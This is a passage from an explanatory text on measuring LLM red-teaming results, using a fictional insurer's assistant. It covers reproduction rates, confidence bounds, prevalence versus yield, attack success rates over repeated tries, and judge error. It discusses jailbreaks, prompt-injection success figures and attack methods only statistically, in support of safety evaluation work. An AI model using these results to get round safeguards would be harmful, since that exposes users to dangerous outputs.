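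Even with a complete record, a finding can't be reproduced on a model that is no longer available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods because of safety or legal concerns. OpenAI scheduled the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later. It sometimes sells continued access through dedicated capacity, but most customers should assume that they will lose the exact model. A serious finding is therefore worth rerunning soon after it is discovered.

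Teams that run an openly published model on their own machines can keep a copy of it, but they would also need to record the hardware and software. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, is a good template. It lists the software versions, processor type, number of requests handled together, sampling settings and maximum reply length. It also gives the judge's model, temperature and exact instructions, which many records omit.

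### Why replies vary, even at temperature zero

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, partly by chance. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs, although in principle it should always give the same one.

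*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large open model gave 80 distinct answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

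Rounding can make repeated runs of the same prompt produce different outputs. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

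Thinking Machines argues that the same prompt can get different replies mainly because the load on the server varies. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment, although none of their text enters her conversation. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this isn't the main reason, because the usual calculations for generating text avoid that problem, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same results.

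The company tested this explanation by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that batch size, and the number and version of the processors, can change replies at temperature zero. It finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the working that follows.

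A *seed*, the starting number for a program's random choices, can make those choices repeat, but it doesn't control the rounding. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. It also returns a *system fingerprint*, which its guidance describes as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. Microsoft, which offers the same feature on Azure, warns that replies may still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Customers in a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, report that the company now marks the seed setting as deprecated. A team should record both values where they exist, since a new fingerprint is a sign that something has changed, but it shouldn't expect them to reproduce the original reply.

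### When the verdict changes too

Variation between runs matters to a red team mainly when it changes the verdict as well as the wording. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

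Across repeated runs, about 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature zero, and about 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. The wording varied much more than the labels. At temperature zero, for example, the model Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the requests, yet its label changed on just 9.2%. This is a good reason to define a reproduced finding by the harmful result rather than by matching text.

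Some of the changes came from the judge, a language model running at its default temperature. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies, but the judge still labelled nine of those sets of replies inconsistently. Rerunning an attempt therefore tests the judge as well as the target system, and the team should save each new output so that someone can check doubtful verdicts.

Larsen's percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial products, because the models were small, the requests were openly harmful, and some of the changes in verdict came from counting partial compliance as a separate label. The pattern across topics may be more widely useful. Requests involving copyright were unstable in 89% of cases, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword, so the groups are rough, but it makes sense that verdicts vary most where the line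 between acceptable and harmful is unclear. That line is unclear in F-07, since the claims manager and the nurse disagreed about a reply that mentioned a doctor.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, and more at higher temperatures. For one model, the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. Three runs are reasonable for a benchmark that gives each request a single label, but far too few for finding a dangerous reply that appears only occasionally, because even a perfectly accurate majority label would be "safe".

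### The reproduction rate of F-07

The invented insurer now reruns A-1187 on build 14, the version the pharmacist tested. It does 50 runs at the product's ordinary settings, because at temperature zero the assistant could give a safe reply nearly every time, or a harmful one nearly every time, and neither result would describe the assistant members will use. Each run starts a new conversation with the same test member, so nothing carries over from the previous run. The team spreads the runs over several days in case the developer's servers behave differently when busy.

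The nurse judges six of the 50 replies harmful, so the reproduction rate is 6/50, or 12%. The original reply doesn't count, because the team chose this input for the harmful result it had already produced. The 12% also means something different from the nine successes in 60 attempts on the finding's record, because those attempts used different messages and these 50 runs all used the same one.

Fifty runs leave a good deal of uncertainty. A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval, which Larsen also uses, suits small samples and low rates:

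[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate (0.12), *n* is the number of runs (50) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula becomes (0.158 ± 0.098)/1.077, which gives an interval from 5.6% to 23.8%. The assistant might give this advice to one in 18 people who sent the message, or to almost one in four. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 3.0% to 21.0%. It is not usable when there are no failures, because it gives an interval from zero to zero.

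If the true rate of harmful replies is 12%, a single run will produce a safe reply 88% of the time, so the engineer's result is unsurprising. An engineer who ran the message ten times and closed the finding as "cannot reproduce" if every reply was safe would still dismiss a real fault 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰).

The team should decide the number of runs before it starts. A tester who stops at the first harmful reply, or keeps going until a long clean streak appears, will get a biased rate. The record should read "6 of 50, build 14, default settings", with the dates and the interval, because "12%" alone would omit the sample size and the system tested.

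### Testing the repair

The lead engineer adds a rule to the system prompt that forbids the assistant from telling members to stop taking a medicine. The result is build 15. The team sends the A-1187 message to it 50 times and gets no harmful replies.

This is good evidence of an improvement. If the rule had made no difference, six failures scattered at random over the 100 runs would all fall in the first 50 only about 1.3% of the time. But the comparison assumes that nothing else changed between the two rounds. Microsoft advises teams to test products both with and without their safeguards. The insurer can do this by rerunning build 14 in the same week as build 15, mixing the runs in random order and hiding the build number from the nurse. If build 14 has stopped failing too, the developer may have changed the model, and the engineer's rule may explain little of the improvement.

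Evidence of improvement isn't evidence that the harm has gone. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean runs leave plausible, known as the one-sided 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.8%. A repaired assistant that still gave dangerous advice to one person in 17 would produce 50 clean runs about once in 20 tries. The *rule of three* approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, which gives 6% here. Some calculators give 7.1% because they report a two-sided interval. Either figure is acceptable if the record states which method was used.

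Lower bounds soon become expensive:

| Clean runs, with no harmful replies | Highest plausible rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the nurse spends a minute on each reply, 299 runs will take her about five hours, and 2,995 will take more than a week of full-time work. An automated judge would be faster but add its own errors. If one of the 299 replies is harmful, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team can't discard that run and carry on. A test that allows for one failure needs 473 runs to reach the 1% bound, and the team has to choose that design in advance.

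The right bound depends on how severe the harm is. For advice that could cause a stroke, 5.8% is too high. Checking whether the system gives the wrong opening hours for the claims office probably doesn't justify 299 runs.

### Testing the repair on other wordings

All these figures describe one message and one configuration. Fifty runs of A-1187 don't show how the model would respond to a member who misspells the drug's name or mentions it only in her third message, because changing the input changes the probabilities from which the model picks its words. Changing the model, the system prompt or the retrieved documents can do the same, so once the insurer moves to build 16, even the result for A-1187 is only a guide to how the system will respond to that message.

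A repair can also be narrower than the fault it is meant to fix, because engineers work from the recorded example and the easiest repair is one that fits it closely. For example, a fixed reply triggered by the phrase "stop taking" would make A-1187 pass every time but leave most of the danger in place.

In the invented case, two testers who haven't seen the new rule write 20 rewordings. They vary the medicine, the writer, the spelling and the order of the story, but every message gives the assistant a chance to recommend an unsafe change of treatment. The team runs each message ten times on build 15. Seven of the 200 replies are harmful, all to two messages in which a member asks how to make her last tablets stretch until the appeal. In those replies, the assistant suggests taking one every other day. The engineer's rule forbids advice to stop a medicine, and the assistant evidently doesn't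 apply it to skipped doses. The insurer's policy already forbids advice to "start, stop or change" a treatment, which covers this case, so the engineer rewrites the rule to match.

It is clearer to report that two of the 20 wordings failed, and to include both wordings, than to give the pooled rate of 7/200, or 3.5%. Those two wordings produced seven harmful replies in 20 runs, or 35%, and the other 18 produced none. The Wilson formula also shouldn't be applied to the 200 runs, because it assumes they are independent, and ten runs of one message resemble each other more than runs of different messages do. Even the clearer report covers only the messages that two testers thought of, so how often the harm occurs among members has to be measured separately.

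Ten runs without a successful attack also don't show that a wording is harmless, since a success rate of up to 25.9% remains plausible. With a fixed budget, a team has to choose between testing more wordings and running each one more times. Running many wordings a few times each is better for finding gaps in a repair, while running one wording many times is better for setting an upper limit on how often a known attack succeeds. The insurer needs both for F-07. It should also rerun the inputs from the other eight successful attempts, which the engineer may not have considered when writing the rule.

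Once the engineer has seen the 20 rewordings, a clean result on them is weaker evidence, because the new rule may work on those messages and few others. The testers should withhold some from the engineer or write new ones for build 16. They should also include ordinary questions about medicines, since an assistant that refuses to discuss any drug would pass every test so far but be of little use to members.

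These messages will remain useful after the developer retires the model. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version may become obsolete when the system changes, and the 12% for build 14 will not apply to a new model. But the insurer can send A-1187 and its rewordings to the replacement before members use it, and start a new count.

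## Why red-team examples do not show how common a harm is

The invented insurer's assistant failed in 12% of the 50 reruns of A-1187, which tested a single message. Across the whole campaign, testers made 2,400 attempts and got 90 harmful outputs, a *yield* of 3.75%. Neither rate shows how often the assistant will mislead members, so a product owner can't conclude from the yield that it will mislead one member in 27.

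Microsoft's guide warns against this mistake when it says not to read examples as "a metric for the pervasiveness of that harm". The guide gives no argument for the warning, but the argument is short.

### Two averages of the same chances

Let *x* stand for everything a person types in one conversation, and *h*(*x*) for the chance that the assistant responds harmfully to it. This chance varies between inputs. For A-1187 it was about 12% on build 14, and for a question about office hours it is presumably close to zero. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of real conversations in which members send input *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of attempts in which testers send it. Then:

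prevalence = Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

expected yield = Σ *Q*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

Prevalence and yield both average the same chances, but prevalence weights them by what members send and yield by what testers send. The two are guaranteed to match only if testers send the same mix of inputs as members, or if every input is equally risky. Red teamers deliberately make *Q* differ from *P* by looking for inputs with a high *h*(*x*).

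*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, compares two public collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a scale where higher means more alike, the attack prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real questions. This is unsurprising, because any collection on a narrow subject would resemble itself more than it resembles general chat, but it confirms that these prompts don't represent ordinary use well.

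In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it built one test set around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests also may not show whether a problem is growing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, standard tests predicted the direction of a significant change in real use only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a method that replays real conversations.

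A pilot by the US standards agency suggests that subtracting a fixed amount from red-team scores wouldn't reliably give the risk in ordinary use. NIST (2025) told red teamers to make a chatbot reveal the plots of television series, and told ordinary testers to learn about a series without spoilers. It then scored the risk out of 10. Based on assessors' labels, the red teamers' conversations scored 3.75 and the ordinary ones 3.58. When NIST included the testers' own impressions, the ordinary conversations scored higher, at 4.29 against 3.55. For a meal planner and a travel planner, red teaming gave the higher score with or without those impressions. These scores combine several questions and aren't rates of harm.

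### Why reweighting fails

Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample. If a pollster interviews islanders at ten times their share of the population, she can count each islander's answer as a tenth. The same correction for a red team would multiply each result by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*):

prevalence = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This algebra is correct, but the insurer can't use it because its testers didn't draw their messages at random from a list with known odds for each. The pharmacist wrote A-1187 because of her training, her instructions and whatever she had just read in the shared spreadsheet. Nobody can say how likely she was to write it, so *Q*(*x*) can't be calculated. More attempts by the same eight people wouldn't solve this, because each new message also depends on what worked before.

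The team could instead weight whole subjects, since it knows how many attempts each goal received. This is an improvement, but it assumes that testers' messages on each subject are as risky as members' messages. That is rarely true, because testers look for difficult wordings.

Reweighting also fails for inputs that testers never tried. The invented campaign covered only English and excluded payments. If some members write in Spanish, *Q*(*x*) is zero for their messages, and there are no results to weight. Kaur describes the extreme case of a system that fails only on inputs that testers hardly ever try and users send almost all the time. The test results could then show no failures even though nearly every real conversation went wrong.

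Some of these gaps are accidental. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends inviting the public to test systems because experts may not anticipate "off-label" uses or failures across languages and cultures. Other gaps are deliberate. The Technology Coalition, an industry body that works against online child sexual abuse, explains in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that the law limits what companies may generate or possess, even for a test. Testers therefore use lawful substitutes and have to guess how well the results apply to illegal material.

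### A dangerous rarity and a common mistake

In finding F-03 of the invented campaign, the assistant gives a member the wrong deadline for appealing against a refused claim. Asking about a date didn't look like a promising attack, so testers tried it only ten times and succeeded twice. The log has two examples of F-03, compared with nine of F-07, the advice to stop a prescribed medicine.

A rough estimate of prevalence is the share of conversations that raise the subject multiplied by the share of those that go wrong. The shares in the third and fourth rows are assumptions.

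| | F-07: advice to stop a medicine | F-03: wrong appeal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at this goal | 60 | 10 |
| Harmful outputs | 9 | 2 |
| Conversations that raise the subject | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Share of those that go wrong | 12% | 20% |
| Conversations affected | 6 per 100,000 | 1,000 per 100,000 |

On these assumptions, F-03 is about 167 times as common as F-07, although the log has fewer than a quarter as many examples of F-03. It may still be right to fix F-07 first, since a stroke is worse than a lost appeal, but that decision should not be based on the number of examples.

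The weakest assumption is that the 12% failure rate, which comes from reruns of a single message, applies to every member who asks about stopping a medicine. In the invented tests of build 15, two rewordings failed 35% of the time and the other 18 never did. The team also chose A-1187 because it had already produced a failure, so it is probably more likely to fail than a typical member's question. If the average question failed 2% of the time, the prevalence would be 1 per 100,000.

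The confidence interval from the reruns, 5.6% to 23.8%, accounts only for chance variation when one message is repeated, so it doesn't cover this problem. Applying it changes the estimate of 6 per 100,000 to a range of about 3 to 12. The estimate also assumes that members use the same build as the testers, and that the insurer knows how often each subject comes up. If one conversation in 500 raised the question of stopping a medicine, F-07 would affect 24 per 100,000 rather than 6.

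The 20% for F-03 comes from only ten attempts. Even if those were a fair sample of members' questions, the Wilson interval would run from about 6% to 51%, or roughly 280 to 2,500 affected conversations per 100,000. Errors of this size would not change the order of the two findings.

### How effort changes the count

If the testers in the invented example had made 600 attempts at the appeal goal instead of ten, they could have expected about 120 wrong deadlines. F-03 would then make up most of the log, even though no member's risk would have changed.

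A Technology Coalition paper says the total number of harmful outputs a company publishes may rise from one year to the next because its system got worse, but also because the company tested more widely, tried new kinds of attack or got better at detecting failures. The paper adds that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts (50%) is a very different result from 500 in 10 million (0.005%).

The Coalition represents companies that would rather not have the public hold high counts against them, but its reasoning is sound, and so is its worry that criticism of high counts rewards companies for testing less. Giving a denominator solves only part of the problem, though, because both 50% and 0.005% are averages over the testers' inputs. A company could lower the rate from 50% to 0.005% by adding millions of easy questions. The paper says that manual red teaming generally isn't meant to be statistically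 representative, and that automated testing offers "more quantitative insights". Automated testing does produce more data, but generating a million attacks with software doesn't make them any more like users' questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other choices that matter: the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. There is now a large experiment on the effect of instructions.

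### An experiment on testers' instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) began *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, the harms they named and the time they allowed, which ran from half an hour to two weeks. They ranged from little more than a request to make the AI behave badly to lists of harms with criteria for each.

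The researchers then took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one exact harm. This made 45 instruction sets. The same model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and an automatic procedure refined them against five target models. This gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable response. Another model scored each response out of ten, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

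| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With worked examples; without | 0.217; 0.144 |
| With a definition of the harm; without | 0.151; 0.187 |
| Short; medium; long | 0.180; 0.149; 0.192 |
| Harm named broadly; more narrowly; exactly | 0.183; 0.161; 0.173 |

Worked examples were associated with 50% more successes, and definitions with fewer. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may prompt a refusal. The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. Exact instructions succeeded most often for psychological harm (0.227) and least often for physical harm (0.125), perhaps because models have the strongest safeguards against requests that name something like a poison.

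Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model typically shifted them by about 1.31. What attackers looked for therefore mattered nearly as much as which system they attacked. The whole statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in results, so much else mattered too.

The target models stayed the same throughout, so giving an attacker worked examples can't have raised the risk the models posed to their users by half.

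Feffer and colleagues discuss the study's limits at length. They assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the gap between 0.217 and 0.144 may partly reflect other differences between those texts. The main experiment used one attacker, one judge and five openly available models, at least one of them compressed in a way that may have weakened its safeguards. The same patterns appeared when a leading commercial model served as attacker and then as target, which partly addresses this limitation.

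No people took part, and the researchers don't regard simulations as a substitute for studies of human testers. We therefore don't know how large the effect would be on the invented insurer's eight testers. Anthropic's crowdworkers provide some evidence that instructions influence people, since their instructions never mentioned code and they never asked for a harmful program.

### What a finding does establish

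Red teaming is good at finding faults that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose the invented insurer had reviewed 2,400 ordinary conversations instead of running its campaign. At a rate of 6 per 100,000 conversations, the chance that none of them contained F-07 is (1 − 0.00006)²⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. The testers found it nine times because they went looking for it. The same sample would have contained about 24 wrong appeal deadlines, so it would have been the better way to notice F-03. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on small trials alone, because a model may give only safe answers in a beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

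A finding shows that the failure is possible. According to Kaur, if a test procedure would wrongly report a failure with probability *ε*, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system can fail in this way by 1/*ε*. If *ε* is 5%, the odds rise twentyfold.

A finding also records how testers caused the failure, which engineers need more than a rate. Microsoft's testers found that a model which read both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when they wrote the same kind of request on an image. An overall failure rate wouldn't have shown that the problem was with images. Knowing how a failure happens also shows who is at risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it.

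The effort needed to produce a finding is also informative. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how difficult the work had been on a scale from 1 to 5. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is completely secure, so defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. A weakness that takes an expert two weeks to exploit is less worrying than one a novice can exploit in two minutes, although the recorded effort also depends on the tester's skill.

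For deliberate misuse, a red team's yield may be closer to reality, because attackers also search for inputs that work. Kaur accepts that a set of attack prompts could resemble real attacks even if it is unlike ordinary traffic, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with. Even an accurate measurement of misuse can soon go out of date, because attackers share what they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, circulate on online forums. A weakness that almost nobody exploits in March may be widely exploited in April.

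Finally, red teaming can uncover harms that nobody had thought to list, which have to be found before anyone can measure them. Microsoft's guide recommends starting with open-ended testing, listing the harms it reveals, and only then measuring them systematically. To see whether a persuasive model could run scams, one Microsoft team connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating a system that could hold a fraudulent conversation by itself. An existing set of test questions would probably not have revealed this. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's similar description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests.

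### When testers find nothing

Suppose the testers sent 300 messages about dental claims and the judge marked no reply as harmful. If the messages were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. But that bound applies only to messages like the testers'. The insurer can't apply it to members' messages without some reason to think they are similar to the testers'.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly when a red team has had limited access or resources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A red team can also miss a harm because its instructions didn't cover it. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

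Even for the kind of message the testers sent, 300 may overstate the number of trials. If a tester adjusts each message based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. A second trial would require a different tester to start again without having seen the first one's work. Three testers who sent 100 messages each would then have completed about three trials, and the 1% bound would no longer apply.

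How much a clean campaign should reassure the insurer depends on how likely the campaign was to find a fault if there was one. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it finds a harmful output when the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so when the system is acceptable. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by:

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, they fall only to two-thirds, because this red team breaks nearly every system and its rare failures to do so are mostly luck.

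The insurer could roughly estimate *q*₁ by giving build 14, which contains F-07, to testers who haven't heard of the fault. If most of them miss it, a clean report on build 16 is weak evidence. A single planted fault can't represent all the unknown ones, and repeating the exercise with several teams would be expensive. Even one trial would still be more informative than assuming the testers are good. Kaur says almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

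A clean test is good evidence against common failures but very poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling clean results worthless. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a failure, the odds of a 1% failure rate relative to a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

By the same calculation, a single example is little evidence of how often failures occur. If exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a failure, the odds that the rate is 1% still drop by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

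### When one example is enough

A harm can be grave enough to justify acting before anyone knows how common it is. The insurer in the invented example was right to put a fixed reply in place for questions about stopping medicines before estimating how often members ask them.

A simple calculation shows why. A repair is worthwhile if the prevalence is higher than:

cost of the repair / (number of conversations × average cost of one failure)

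Suppose the repair costs $5,000, members hold a million conversations a year, and a failure costs $10,000 on average, allowing for the chance of a stroke. The repair then pays for itself within a year if the assistant fails more than once in two million conversations. The rough estimate for F-07 was 6 per 100,000, or 120 in two million. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the repair would still pay for itself within a year. One example was enough to justify the repair because it showed that the failure was possible, and the repair was cheap enough to be worth making at almost any plausible prevalence.

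More serious harms also require stronger evidence of safety. In Kaur's version, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and begins with even odds that the system is unsafe. The regulator should then require enough evidence to bring those odds down to 1 in 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% to this standard takes 915 trials without a failure. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097, which few teams could run. A single failure may therefore be enough to stop a launch that hundreds of clean trials would not be enough to approve.

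The objection has limits, though, because an alarming output isn't always evidence of a grave harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could act on it or could have done as much with a web search. This criticism matters less for F-07 than for outputs about weapons, since anyone can stop taking a tablet.

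Major decisions also need more evidence than an example provides. Suppose an executive wants to withdraw the invented assistant because of F-07. Members would then ring the claims office or search the web, and some would get bad advice there too. To know whether withdrawal would make members safer, the insurer would have to compare how often the assistant and these alternatives give dangerous advice, and it can't get those rates from the red team's log.

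## When attack success rates can be compared

People use the percentages in a red team's log to compare systems, even though the log can't show how often members encounter a harm. A product owner at the invented insurer may want to know whether build 16 of the assistant is safer than build 14, or whether another developer's model would resist attacks better. The usual evidence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs often can't support such comparisons, because two ASRs may measure different things.

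### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose that in a trial, 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know the survival rates for future patients, which the trial can only estimate. Statisticians call the trial's figures *estimates* and the unknown rates in the wider population *estimands*. An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, and its estimand is the attack success probability, *α*.

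Three choices define *α*. The *success criteria* settle which replies count as harmful. The *goal distribution* describes what attackers want and how much weight each aim gets. The *conditions* cover whatever helps or limits the attacker, such as the number of tries and access to the system. In the simplest case, with one try per goal:

*α* = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1], for a goal *P* drawn at random from the goal distribution

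ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*L*(*Pᵢ*), *Pᵢ*)

*L*(*P*) is the system's reply to an attack with goal *P*, and *s* is the verdict that a perfect application of the success criteria would give. The team uses the judge *J* in place of *s*, and the *n* goals on its list in place of the whole distribution. For the fictional insurer, a nurse's verdicts represent the safety policy, and 20 goals represent everything that might go wrong.

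Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). First, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, called estimands, must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence. Two-year survival on one drug, for example, can't be meaningfully compared with three-year survival on another, however large the trials are. Second, each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand. Confidence intervals can't show that either requirement is met, because they account only for chance. A precise definition isn't enough either, since a team could define harm as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would not measure safety.

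### How the number of tries changes the rate

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*

If each try at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% in 15 tries, 39% in 50 tries and 98% in 392 tries. A team can therefore raise its attack success rate just by allowing more tries.

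Huang and colleagues compared their attack method with an older one on Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the older method got one reply per goal, while the new method got 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The 0.31 estimates how often a single reply is harmful, and the 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is.

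The new method may still be better, but these numbers can't show it. A fairer test would give both methods 392 tries. Even then, the methods might require different amounts of work, because the older one takes 500 preparatory steps for each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether repeating a prompt is enough to get a harmful reply. They took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, to a small version of Llama 2 50 times. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply was judged harmful. In the original study, the best of the 17 attack methods had a success rate of 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a researcher who claims that a new attack works should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries. Llama 2 is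 old, so the 83% doesn't show how current models behave, but with them too, more tries raise the chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

Readers can't predict the success rate after many tries from the one-try rate unless they also know how the risk is spread over the goals. Suppose one system has a 5% chance of failing on each try at each of 20 goals, and another always fails on one goal and never on the other 19. Both have a one-try rate of 5%. After 50 tries, the expected rate is 92% for the first system and still 5% for the second.

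Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan, a security company, for one of Anthropic's models. Attackers who hid instructions in a prompt succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 99% of the time with 100 tries, so some targets were evidently much harder than others.

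Researchers also use the name ASR for rates that differ in other ways:

| Variant | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One try | Goals for which a single reply is harmful |
| At least once in *K* tries | Goals for which any of *K* replies is harmful |
| At least one of several attacks | Goals for which any attack on a list works |
| Best single attack, new goals | Goals achieved by the attack that did best on an earlier set |
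| Best single attack, same goals | Goals achieved by the attack that did best on this very set |

Suppose a team has three attacks, and each achieves a different third of the goals. At least one attack achieves every goal, so the combined success rate is 100%, but the best single attack achieves only 33%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some researchers use "Top-1" for the first figure and others use it for the second. Scoring the best attack on the same goals used to pick it also overstates its success rate, because part of its lead may be luck.

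### When the judge makes mistakes

Two teams can agree on the goals and the number of tries and still get misleading rates from an imperfect judge. For one try per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

E(ASR) = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

E(ASR) is the average attack success rate the team would get if it repeated the test many times. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. As before, *α* is the true probability of success.

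In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of replies from each system. The systems nevertheless score 0.46 and 0.60 on average, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, *α* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
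| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on system B. A reader who knows only that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would conclude that system B is less safe.

Solving the formula for *α* gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

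*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for system B. To use the correction, a team needs trusted human verdicts on a sample of replies from each system, since error rates measured on one may not apply to the other.

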